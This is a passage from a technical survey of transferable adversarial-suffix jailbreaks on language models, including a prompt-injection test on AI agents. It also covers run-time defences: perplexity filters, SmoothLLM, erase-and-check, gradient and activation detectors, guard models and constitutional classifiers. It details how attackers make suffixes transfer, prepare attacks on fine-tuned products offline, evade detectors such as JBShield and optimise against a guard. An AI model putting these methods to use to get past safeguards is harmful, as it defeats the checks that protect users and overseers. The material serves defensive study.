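| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the above suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

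People usually quote the last row, where a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked: the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. (The paper's running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly more than its table.) Single suffixes did much worse. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests, but just asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" succeeded on 13.1%. Zou and colleagues also counted successes leniently for PaLM 2, sampling eight replies to each prompt and counting a success if any of them complied. Claude 2's 2.1% is eight requests out of 388.

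Joining the suffixes into one longer string raised the attack's success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

More optimisation doesn't always improve transfer. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the search and then levelled off. Success on the commercial models rose at first but fell as the search continued, apparently because the later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the four source models. An attacker can't detect this overfitting from the loss, so it is sensible to save suffixes throughout the run and test them on a model left out of the search.

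Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making it a partial copy, or distillation, of its target. Attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer well between a model and its distilled copies. The paper's results give this explanation only limited support, because the Vicuna suffixes raised success by 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and by almost as much, 31.7 points, on PaLM 2, a Google model whose outputs Vicuna did not copy. The comparison is imperfect because PaLM 2 gave eight replies per prompt.

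A better test would use a model trained on some other model's outputs. Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, and these suffixes had the highest average success across the commercial models. If distillation is the explanation, their advantage should be largest on Claude, but an average over several targets can't show whether it is.

Before publishing, the researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the published examples to stop working. The 2023 figures are therefore evidence that suffixes can transfer from small open models to commercial ones, but they don't show how often this happens now.

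### Open models with stronger safety training

Meade and colleagues tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models, where no hidden filter or unannounced update could affect the result. They repeated the Vicuna and Guanaco searches three times each and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. They averaged the results over the three suffixes, which is stricter than counting a success if any one of them works.

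The suffixes transferred to some models, such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, which had all been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes optimised on models trained this way didn't transfer reliably to other such models, even within one family. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

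Some of these failures probably reflect weak searches. Three suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. Better optimisers now exist, and Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that none exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. Their results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues, but they rule out the generalisation that a suffix optimised on a few open models will work on nearly any model.

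In one experiment, they trained the base version of Llama 2 on replies by Llama-2-7B-Chat to see whether the copy would inherit the original's robustness. Without a suffix, the copy seemed as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets. But attacks on the copy succeeded within the first few optimisation steps, unlike attacks on the original. Low compliance with plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a suffix optimised on another model.

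### Transfer to newer commercial models

Later attacks have increased transfer to GPT-3.5 far more than to its successors. *TAO-Attack* used 25 requests to optimise one universal suffix per method on Vicuna-7B, then tested each suffix on a larger set that included those 25.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 2 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
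| I-GCG | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TAO-Attack | 82 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The gain on GPT-3.5 is large, but it comes from a single suffix per method. On the other three models, the methods differ by only a handful of requests. The table doesn't include results for requests without a suffix. GPT-4 complied with 8% of such requests in 2023, so the suffix may contribute little even to TAO-Attack's best result outside GPT-3.5.

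Older models remain easier to attack than newer ones even when the attacker makes many attempts. Rajput and Subramanyam generated a hundred suffixes per request and succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. An earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4o with the same number of attempts, and its success depended strongly on which models had supplied its training suffixes.

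GPT-5 resisted attacks that worked on GPT-4.1. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), seven earlier attacks succeeded on 4% to 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. The paper's own attack, SRA+, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 19% to GPT-5. The researchers report that in many cases the model began to write a harmful answer and a separate detection layer intercepted it. A low transfer rate on a commercial service may therefore reflect its filters as much as the model itself.

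The highest recent transfer figures come from attacks that use readable text. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with prompts written by a language model trained to write jailbreaks, adjusts their embeddings by gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-14B, and converts the result back into text. One version searches for states where the attack objective is high and stable, and the other for states where it changes quickly.

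| Target | Stable version (%) | Sensitive version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 |

These rates don't show that the gradient produced the transfer. The starting prompts are themselves jailbreaks, and they succeeded in about 18% of cases on the source model before optimisation. The comparison doesn't include their success rate on the three commercial models, so the optimised prompts might work little or no better there than the starting prompts.

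Comparing the two versions is more informative because both began with the same prompts. The sensitive version did better on every target model, even though the stable version did better on the source model (64.5% against 58.0%). This fits the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw, where the attack that worked best on the source model did not work best on other models.

Readable attacks made without gradients can also transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved simulated conversations against the open model gpt-oss-120B and replayed the 40 most harmful, unchanged, on commercial models. Average success on Claude models was between about 6% and 16%. Because these experiments use different requests and judges, they can't establish how much more easily a readable prompt transfers than a meaningless suffix. They do show that blocking suffix transfer would not block all transfer. GPT-5 and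 Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so none of these results covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Injections against agents

The most detailed recent test of GCG transfer concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Hofer and colleagues attacked AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. In each area, they combined five ordinary user tasks with four malicious goals, for 80 pairs overall. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it. An attack counted as successful only if the software found that the agent had carried out the attacker's action in the simulated environment, such as sending an email.

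The transfer test applied injections optimised on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, to seven other models. It used 20 of the task pairs and included only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Some injections were specific to one pair of tasks, while universal ones used the same added tokens across many pairs. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Task-specific injections | Universal injections |
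|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

On Qwen3-32B, universal injections kept about three quarters of their original success and task-specific ones about two fifths, probably because an injection that has to work in many situations depends less on the details of any one model. Success fell only moderately as the Qwen models grew from 4 to 235 billion parameters but nearly disappeared outside the Qwen family, so model size alone can't explain the failures on GPT-5 and Claude. The researchers had removed injections that never worked on the source model, so an attacker who transferred every injection would succeed less often than these figures suggest.

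An attacker who can query the target has a better option in TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), in which one language model writes injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the most promising attempts. Hofer and colleagues found that universal TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and universal GCG 24.1%, although only GCG had access to the weights. A task-specific TAP run took about 0.6 hours, less than half as long as a GCG run.

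TAP's lead depends on a capable attacking model. Universal TAP reached the 45.2% above when GPT-5 wrote the injections, but only 10.7%, less than half of GCG's rate, when GPT-5-mini wrote them. When GPT-5 was the target, TAP succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and at least one of its four universal injections worked on 30% of task pairs. Because TAP could adapt to GPT-5's responses and the transferred GCG injections could not, comparing their results on GPT-5 measures the value of access to the target rather than the quality of the two searches.

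These results can't be read directly as jailbreak rates, because many of the planted instructions are for actions a model wouldn't normally refuse, such as sending an ordinary email. The attack has to divert the agent from its user's task and get it to call the right tool with the right arguments. A suffix that does this may transfer more or less easily than one that weakens refusal.

### Three predictors of transfer

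To find out why some suffixes transfer, Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Three quantities based on the refusal direction helped to predict success.

Write $r$ for that direction, $a$ for the activation at the end of the plain request, and $a'$ for the activation once the suffix is added. The first predictor, refusal connectivity, is how strongly the plain request activates refusal, $a \cdot r$. The second is the suffix's push away from refusal, $a \cdot r - a' \cdot r$. The third is its orthogonal shift, the size of the change at right angles to $r$:

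$$\text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert (a' - \text{proj}_r\, a') - (a - \text{proj}_r\, a) \rVert$$

Here $\text{proj}_r\, a$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $r$. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with $r = (1, 0)$, $a = (3, 1)$ and $a' = (0.5, 2)$. The refusal connectivity is 3, and the push is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Removing the parts along $r$ leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the orthogonal shift is 1. This suffix has removed most of the refusal signal and also changed the rest of the activation.

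Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the odds of success from all three quantities. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
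| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen ($e^{3.05}$) and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's connection to refusal matters more. Orthogonal shift on its own correlates with success on all four models, but on two of them its effect changes sign when the formula includes the other predictors. Its separate contribution is therefore small and uncertain.

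Whether a suffix works on a new request depends little on how similar that request is in meaning to the one the suffix was optimised for. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and almost none on Vicuna, whereas the fixed effects in the three-predictor formula explained between 19% on Llama 3.2 and 69% on Qwen.

The researchers also tested whether changing a request's refusal connectivity changes its vulnerability. They had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions with weaker refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

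Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. This may be because attacking a resistant source model requires stronger suffixes, but Qwen is also easier to attack. Meade and colleagues could not get attacks on resistant models to transfer to other resistant models, which suggests that the target matters at least as much as the source. Push also predicted which suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to analyse.

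An attacker can't use these measurements to choose a suffix for a closed model, because computing the push requires the model's activations. The attacker can measure the push on a surrogate model instead, but this helps only if the two models represent refusal in similar ways, which is most likely when both were derived from the same model.

### A known base and its fine-tuned descendants

Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open model on their own data and keeping the new weights private. An attacker who knows which open model they used has a model similar to the target. Fine-tuning usually teaches a new task without redoing the safety training, so much of the internal structure that a suffix exploits can survive. The same suffix may also work on many products built on that open model, including future ones. The attacker can do all the optimisation offline, so limits on queries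 to the product don't restrict the search.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five datasets for general instructions, programming and mathematics. They call the released models "pretrained", although these models already had safety training. GCG suffixes transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were optimised on its own base model than when they were optimised on an unrelated one.

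GCG suffixes optimized on a base model transferred only partly to models fine-tuned from it. On 100 AdvBench requests, they succeeded in 9.4% to 39.6% of attempts against the fine-tuned models, depending on the base, while GCG run directly on the fine-tuned weights succeeded in 29.6% to 70.2%. An attacker with only the base model therefore had about a third to just over half the success rate of one with the private weights. The transfer rates count only prompts that worked on both models, so they reflect failures of the search on the base model as well as failures to transfer.

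The attacker can improve on this by first testing jailbreaks on their own fine-tuned models. In *One Leak Away*, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the base model on unrelated tasks, checks which jailbreaks still work on them, and trains a linear classifier to predict this from the base model's activations alone. On models derived from Llama-2-7B, classifiers using activations from the middle layers onward predicted whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen fine-tuned model with about 75% accuracy. This held even when the unseen model had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the attacker's copies had not.

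Each classifier supplies a direction $u_m$ in activation space that points towards transferable prompts. The attack, called probe-guided projection, looks for a suffix that moves the base model's activations along these directions while still jailbreaking the base. With $h(x_0)$ for the activation on the plain request and $h(x)$ for the activation with the suffix, it maximises

$$\big[h(x) - h(x_0)\big] \cdot u_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[h(x) - h(x_0)\big] \cdot u_m$$

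averaged over several layers. The first term favours success on the base, the second favours survival on the $M$ fine-tuned copies, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Probe-guided projection succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests to fine-tuned models that the attacker had never queried. On all eight model families, it beat GCG run directly on the private weights. But the two attacks also search differently. The main version of probe-guided projection evolves a population of suffixes, which can start from handwritten jailbreaks, while GCG swaps tokens one at a time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the base model is more useful to an attacker than the target's own weights. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a public model can't rely on private weights for strong protection. Before release, it should test the product with attacks optimised on the base model, since an outsider can prepare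 the same attacks without access to the product.

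## Detecting or disrupting the attack at run time

A service that runs a language model can inspect or alter each message before the model answers it, or inspect the reply before the user sees it. These defences don't change the model's weights, so a company can use them to protect a model it cannot retrain. But they protect only the service that applies them, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out. Each defence also relies on a particular property of the attack or the harmful answer, and fails without it.

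### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes look random, and a language model can measure how random. The perplexity of a text of $t$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that the filter would reject a request only because of its suffix. On five open models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes got through.

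They also tested a version that divides the prompt into ten-token chunks and rejects it if any chunk is too improbable. This helps with long prompts, where ordinary text can mask an improbable suffix. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 69, but the chunks that contain the suffix still score 10,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token in light of its neighbours to locate the suspicious stretch.

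Harmless text can look random too. The plain filter rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the chunked one 8.9%, with a high of 16% on one model. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the plain filter would reject about 63 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. Jain and colleagues call this untenable for a filter that refuses all the prompts it flags, and suggest sending them to further checks instead.

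Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied what triggers false alarms. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

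Length helps separate GCG prompts from benign prompts with extreme perplexity scores, because a GCG prompt contains a complete request plus a suffix, whereas many of those benign prompts are very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity is similar to that of ordinary text.

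Attackers can also optimise for fluency. Jain and colleagues found that GCG struggled to lower perplexity and obtain an answer at the same time, but this was a limit of the optimiser they had in 2023. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported suffixes with a perplexity well below that of natural prompts. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable injections and poorly against readable ones. A perplexity filter may add almost no computation, since the model already calculates the token probabilities it needs, so it remains a reasonable way to stop unmodified GCG.

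### SmoothLLM and its vote

Optimised suffixes are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing a few characters in GCG suffixes at least halved the attack's success rate at nearly every level of change. Changing 10% of the characters could reduce it to below 1%.

Their defence makes $N$ copies of each incoming prompt and randomly alters a fixed share of the characters in every copy. It alters the request as well as any suffix, because it cannot detect where a suffix begins. The model answers all the copies, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or safe. If more than half are jailbreaks, the user receives one of those answers. Otherwise, the user receives one of the safe answers.

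Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy breaks the suffix. If the copies are independent, the probability that the user gets a safe answer is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Suppose SmoothLLM makes 10 altered copies of a prompt, and each copy breaks the adversarial suffix with probability $\alpha = 0.7$. At least six copies break the suffix with probability about 0.85. SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe, so five are enough, which raises the probability to about 0.95. Voting helps only when most copies break the suffix. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the ten-copy vote is safe 37% of the time, slightly less than the 40% for a single altered copy.

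To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that at least $k$ of the randomly changed characters are in the suffix. For example, if a ten-character prompt ends in a five-character suffix and the defence changes two characters at random, $\alpha$ is $1 - \binom{5}{2}/\binom{10}{2} = 0.78$ when one changed suffix character is enough to stop the attack, and 0.22 when it takes two.

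The guarantee therefore applies only to suffixes that meet the assumption, and real ones generally don't. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured a gradual decline instead of a sudden failure. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after $k$ random replacements as

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

This gives about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack survives $k$ or more changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, which leads to the bound

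$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the suffix})$$

This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. A new attack that produces sturdier suffixes has a different $\varepsilon$, and the old certificate does not cover it.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, replacing scattered characters in more than six copies of the prompt cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Two copies with 10% of characters replaced cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1% respectively, because a tie counts as safe and the attack therefore fails if the changes disrupt it in either copy. The defence was designed for suffixes, but it also halved the success rate of PAIR's readable prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4.

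Every extra copy requires the model to generate another full answer, and the altered characters also damage honest requests. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever at least one copy gets a safe answer. Taken literally, that rule would let an attack through even when the changes had broken its suffix in most copies, because the model would then answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. Robey and colleagues report similar robustness with this variant, so their implementation may differ from the description.

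Changing more characters can appear to make the defence worse. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses changes that preserve the meaning instead of random character changes, to reduce the harm to ordinary requests.

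SmoothLLM also requires a judge to check every answer at run time. A service with a reliable judge could use it to check a single ordinary answer and refuse if the judge flags a jailbreak, as an output guard does.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile a suffix is. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, erasing up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

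For the proof, suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, which the filter flags. This holds however the attacker found the suffix, and even if the filter would not flag the full prompt.

The method is therefore certain to catch a share of harmful requests at least equal to the filter's accuracy on plain requests, which a tester can measure without running any attack. On AdvBench, this accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. However, they trained it on AdvBench requests, which are so repetitive that the 100% may not hold for different requests.

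The certificate doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form, or requests that an attacker rewords. It also doesn't guarantee that safe prompts will pass. Each shortened version of a prompt gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm, so Kumar and colleagues measured how often safe prompts passed. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of them and the DistilBERT filter 98%.

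The number of checks depends on where the added tokens might be. The table gives approximate numbers for a prompt of $n = 100$ tokens and a limit of $d = 20$.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth in checks | Checks for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | $nd$ | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | more than $10^{20}$ |

With a small filter, protecting against suffixes takes a manageable amount of computation. Full protection against scattered tokens is infeasible, although Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that needed it. When they checked only a random 30% of the shortened versions, they still caught more than 90% of GCG prompts, but this sampling does not guarantee that the filter will check the original request.

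### Detectors that read gradients

GradSafe, a detector from 2024, turns the attacker's main tool to the defender's use. It adds a compliant reply such as "Sure" to the prompt and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Here the gradient is with respect to the model's weights, as in training, but the software doesn't update them. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions on certain weights, so GradSafe compares each new gradient with a stored average:

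$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the chosen set of weights, $t$ the compliant reply, $x \oplus t$ the prompt followed by that reply, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ the average gradient over known harmful prompts. A score near 1 suggests a harmful request. The computation takes one backward pass and doesn't require the model to write an answer first. Gradient Cuff instead checks the value of a loss that measures refusal and the size of that loss's gradient, which tends to be larger for malicious prompts. It doesn't need a stored average gradient.

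GradSafe was designed for single prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested it on 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several turns. They scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

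GradSafe, run on Llama 3.1 8B with groups of three messages, reached an AUC of 0.98 when the benign examples were 183 conversations written by a language model. The AUC was 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Sheta and colleagues counted some jailbreak attempts in the WildChat sample as benign, which inflates the 91% figure somewhat, but correcting for this would hardly make the detector usable at that threshold.

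Scoring all the user's messages together detected attacks less well than scoring each message separately (AUC 0.74 versus 0.81), probably because harmless messages dilute the signal. Even scoring messages separately caught only about half the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of benign conversations.

The results also depended on the attack and the model. On 149 successful conversations generated by Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates from innocent questions, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, so the detector tended to rate the grouped messages as safer than ordinary chat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was at most 0.59 in every setting, even for the human-written attacks. A service would therefore have to calibrate the detector on its own model and traffic. The experiment doesn't show how well GradSafe detects GCG, because none of these attacks used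 optimised suffixes.

### Detectors that read activations

JBShield checks the model's activations for two signals: a "toxic" direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and a "jailbreak" direction that separates attacks from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt only if both signals are strong. Its developers reported that in some settings no GCG attack succeeded, not even those meant to weaken the toxic signal.

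In *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), suffixes optimised with knowledge of the JBShield detector succeeded on up to 53.4% of requests to Llama 3 8B in the main test. JBShield can also adjust the activations of a flagged prompt to restore refusal, and the suffixes succeeded on up to 30.7% of requests when it did so. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not remove the weakness.

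Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, representation trajectory verification (RTV), which measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. They had noticed that their suffixes weakened the usual sign of a harmful request at layer 18, but the sign partly returned by layer 32. Neither harmless prompts nor harmful prompts without a suffix showed this pattern.

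The fifteen measurements form a fingerprint $f(x)$. RTV computes its distance from the average fingerprint of harmless prompts, allowing for how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements vary together:

$$d_+(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_+)^\top\, \Sigma_+^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_+)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the average and $\Sigma_+$ the covariance matrix. RTV computes the distance $d_-$ from plain harmful prompts in the same way and flags the prompt if the smaller of the two distances is too large. With one measurement, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the group's average. If harmless prompts average −0.2, harmful ones average 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.05 is five standard deviations from each group and looks suspicious. RTV lets plain harmful requests through because the model should refuse those itself.

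RTV caught all 164 suffixes optimised against JBShield when its threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. Its AUC was 0.99. When Derya and Sunar optimised new suffixes with full knowledge of RTV, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. They argue that evading RTV conflicts with suppressing refusal, because suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from that of a harmless prompt.

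RTV isn't always better. It detected 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with 98% for JBShield, and only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. JBShield had the advantage of 30 calibration examples from each type of attack, whereas RTV used none. All the experiments were on Llama 3 8B, and only RTV's designers had tried to defeat it.

### Guard models that read prompts or answers

A guard model is a separate classifier that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama model trained to apply a list of unsafe categories. A guard that reads only the prompt is fast but can miss prompts that will produce harmful answers. In tests by Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), Llama Guard 2 detected 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama 3 70B.

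A guard that checks the model's answer has an advantage against suffix attacks, because they aim to produce the harmful content that the guard is meant to detect. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) applied Llama Guard 3 to the answers of 13 models. This reduced GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 8.5%, and that of the paper's own suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%. The guard blocked a similar share of attacks regardless of how the suffix was made.

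The drawback of checking answers is that the main model has to write them first. Cai and colleagues avoid this by having a very small model write 20 rough answers to each prompt, which Llama Guard 2 then checks. The service rejects the prompt if the guard flags at least four of them (more than 15%). Otherwise, the main model answers as usual.

They present this as a defensive use of transfer, since a prompt that jailbreaks a large model may also get an unsafe answer from a small one. Transfer may not be the whole explanation, because one of the draft models, OPT-125M, has no chat training and might answer the harmful request even without the suffix. The comparison was with benign instructions, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations, but either would make the drafts useful to the guard.

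The OPT version missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 applied only to the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG and under 8% for AutoDAN, so it helped most with gibberish suffixes. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard and up to 334 seconds for a guard that ran after the main model had completed its answer. The OPT version and the prompt-only guard both handled 98% of benign prompts correctly, compared with 88% for a perplexity filter.

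### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The most thoroughly tested guards with published results are those Anthropic built for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it, so the service can stop an answer partway. The developers list GCG among the attacks that the answer classifier counters. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased the computation needed by 23%.

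Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past this arrangement when neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers then tried to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

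| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The first two rows alone are weak evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The third row also supports an improvement and has a larger sample, but the questions and rewards had changed by then.

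The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system. A small classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange, the average total is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units instead of 3. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it only refers an exchange for a closer look and doesn't refuse it. With other engineering improvements, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Expert testers outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

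The latest version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Training averages the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier, because the two tend to detect different things.

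This system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic and used 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. That classifier used about one and a half times as much computation as the older pair, so the new system should need roughly 4% as much as the pair. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got all eight answers in detail comparable to what an unguarded model gives. The testers were people looking for jailbreaks by any means, so these results don't measure resistance to gradient attacks specifically.

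### Why the guard's weights should stay secret

An attacker who holds the weights of both the model and its guard can treat them as one system and search for an input that satisfies both:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}}(x)$$

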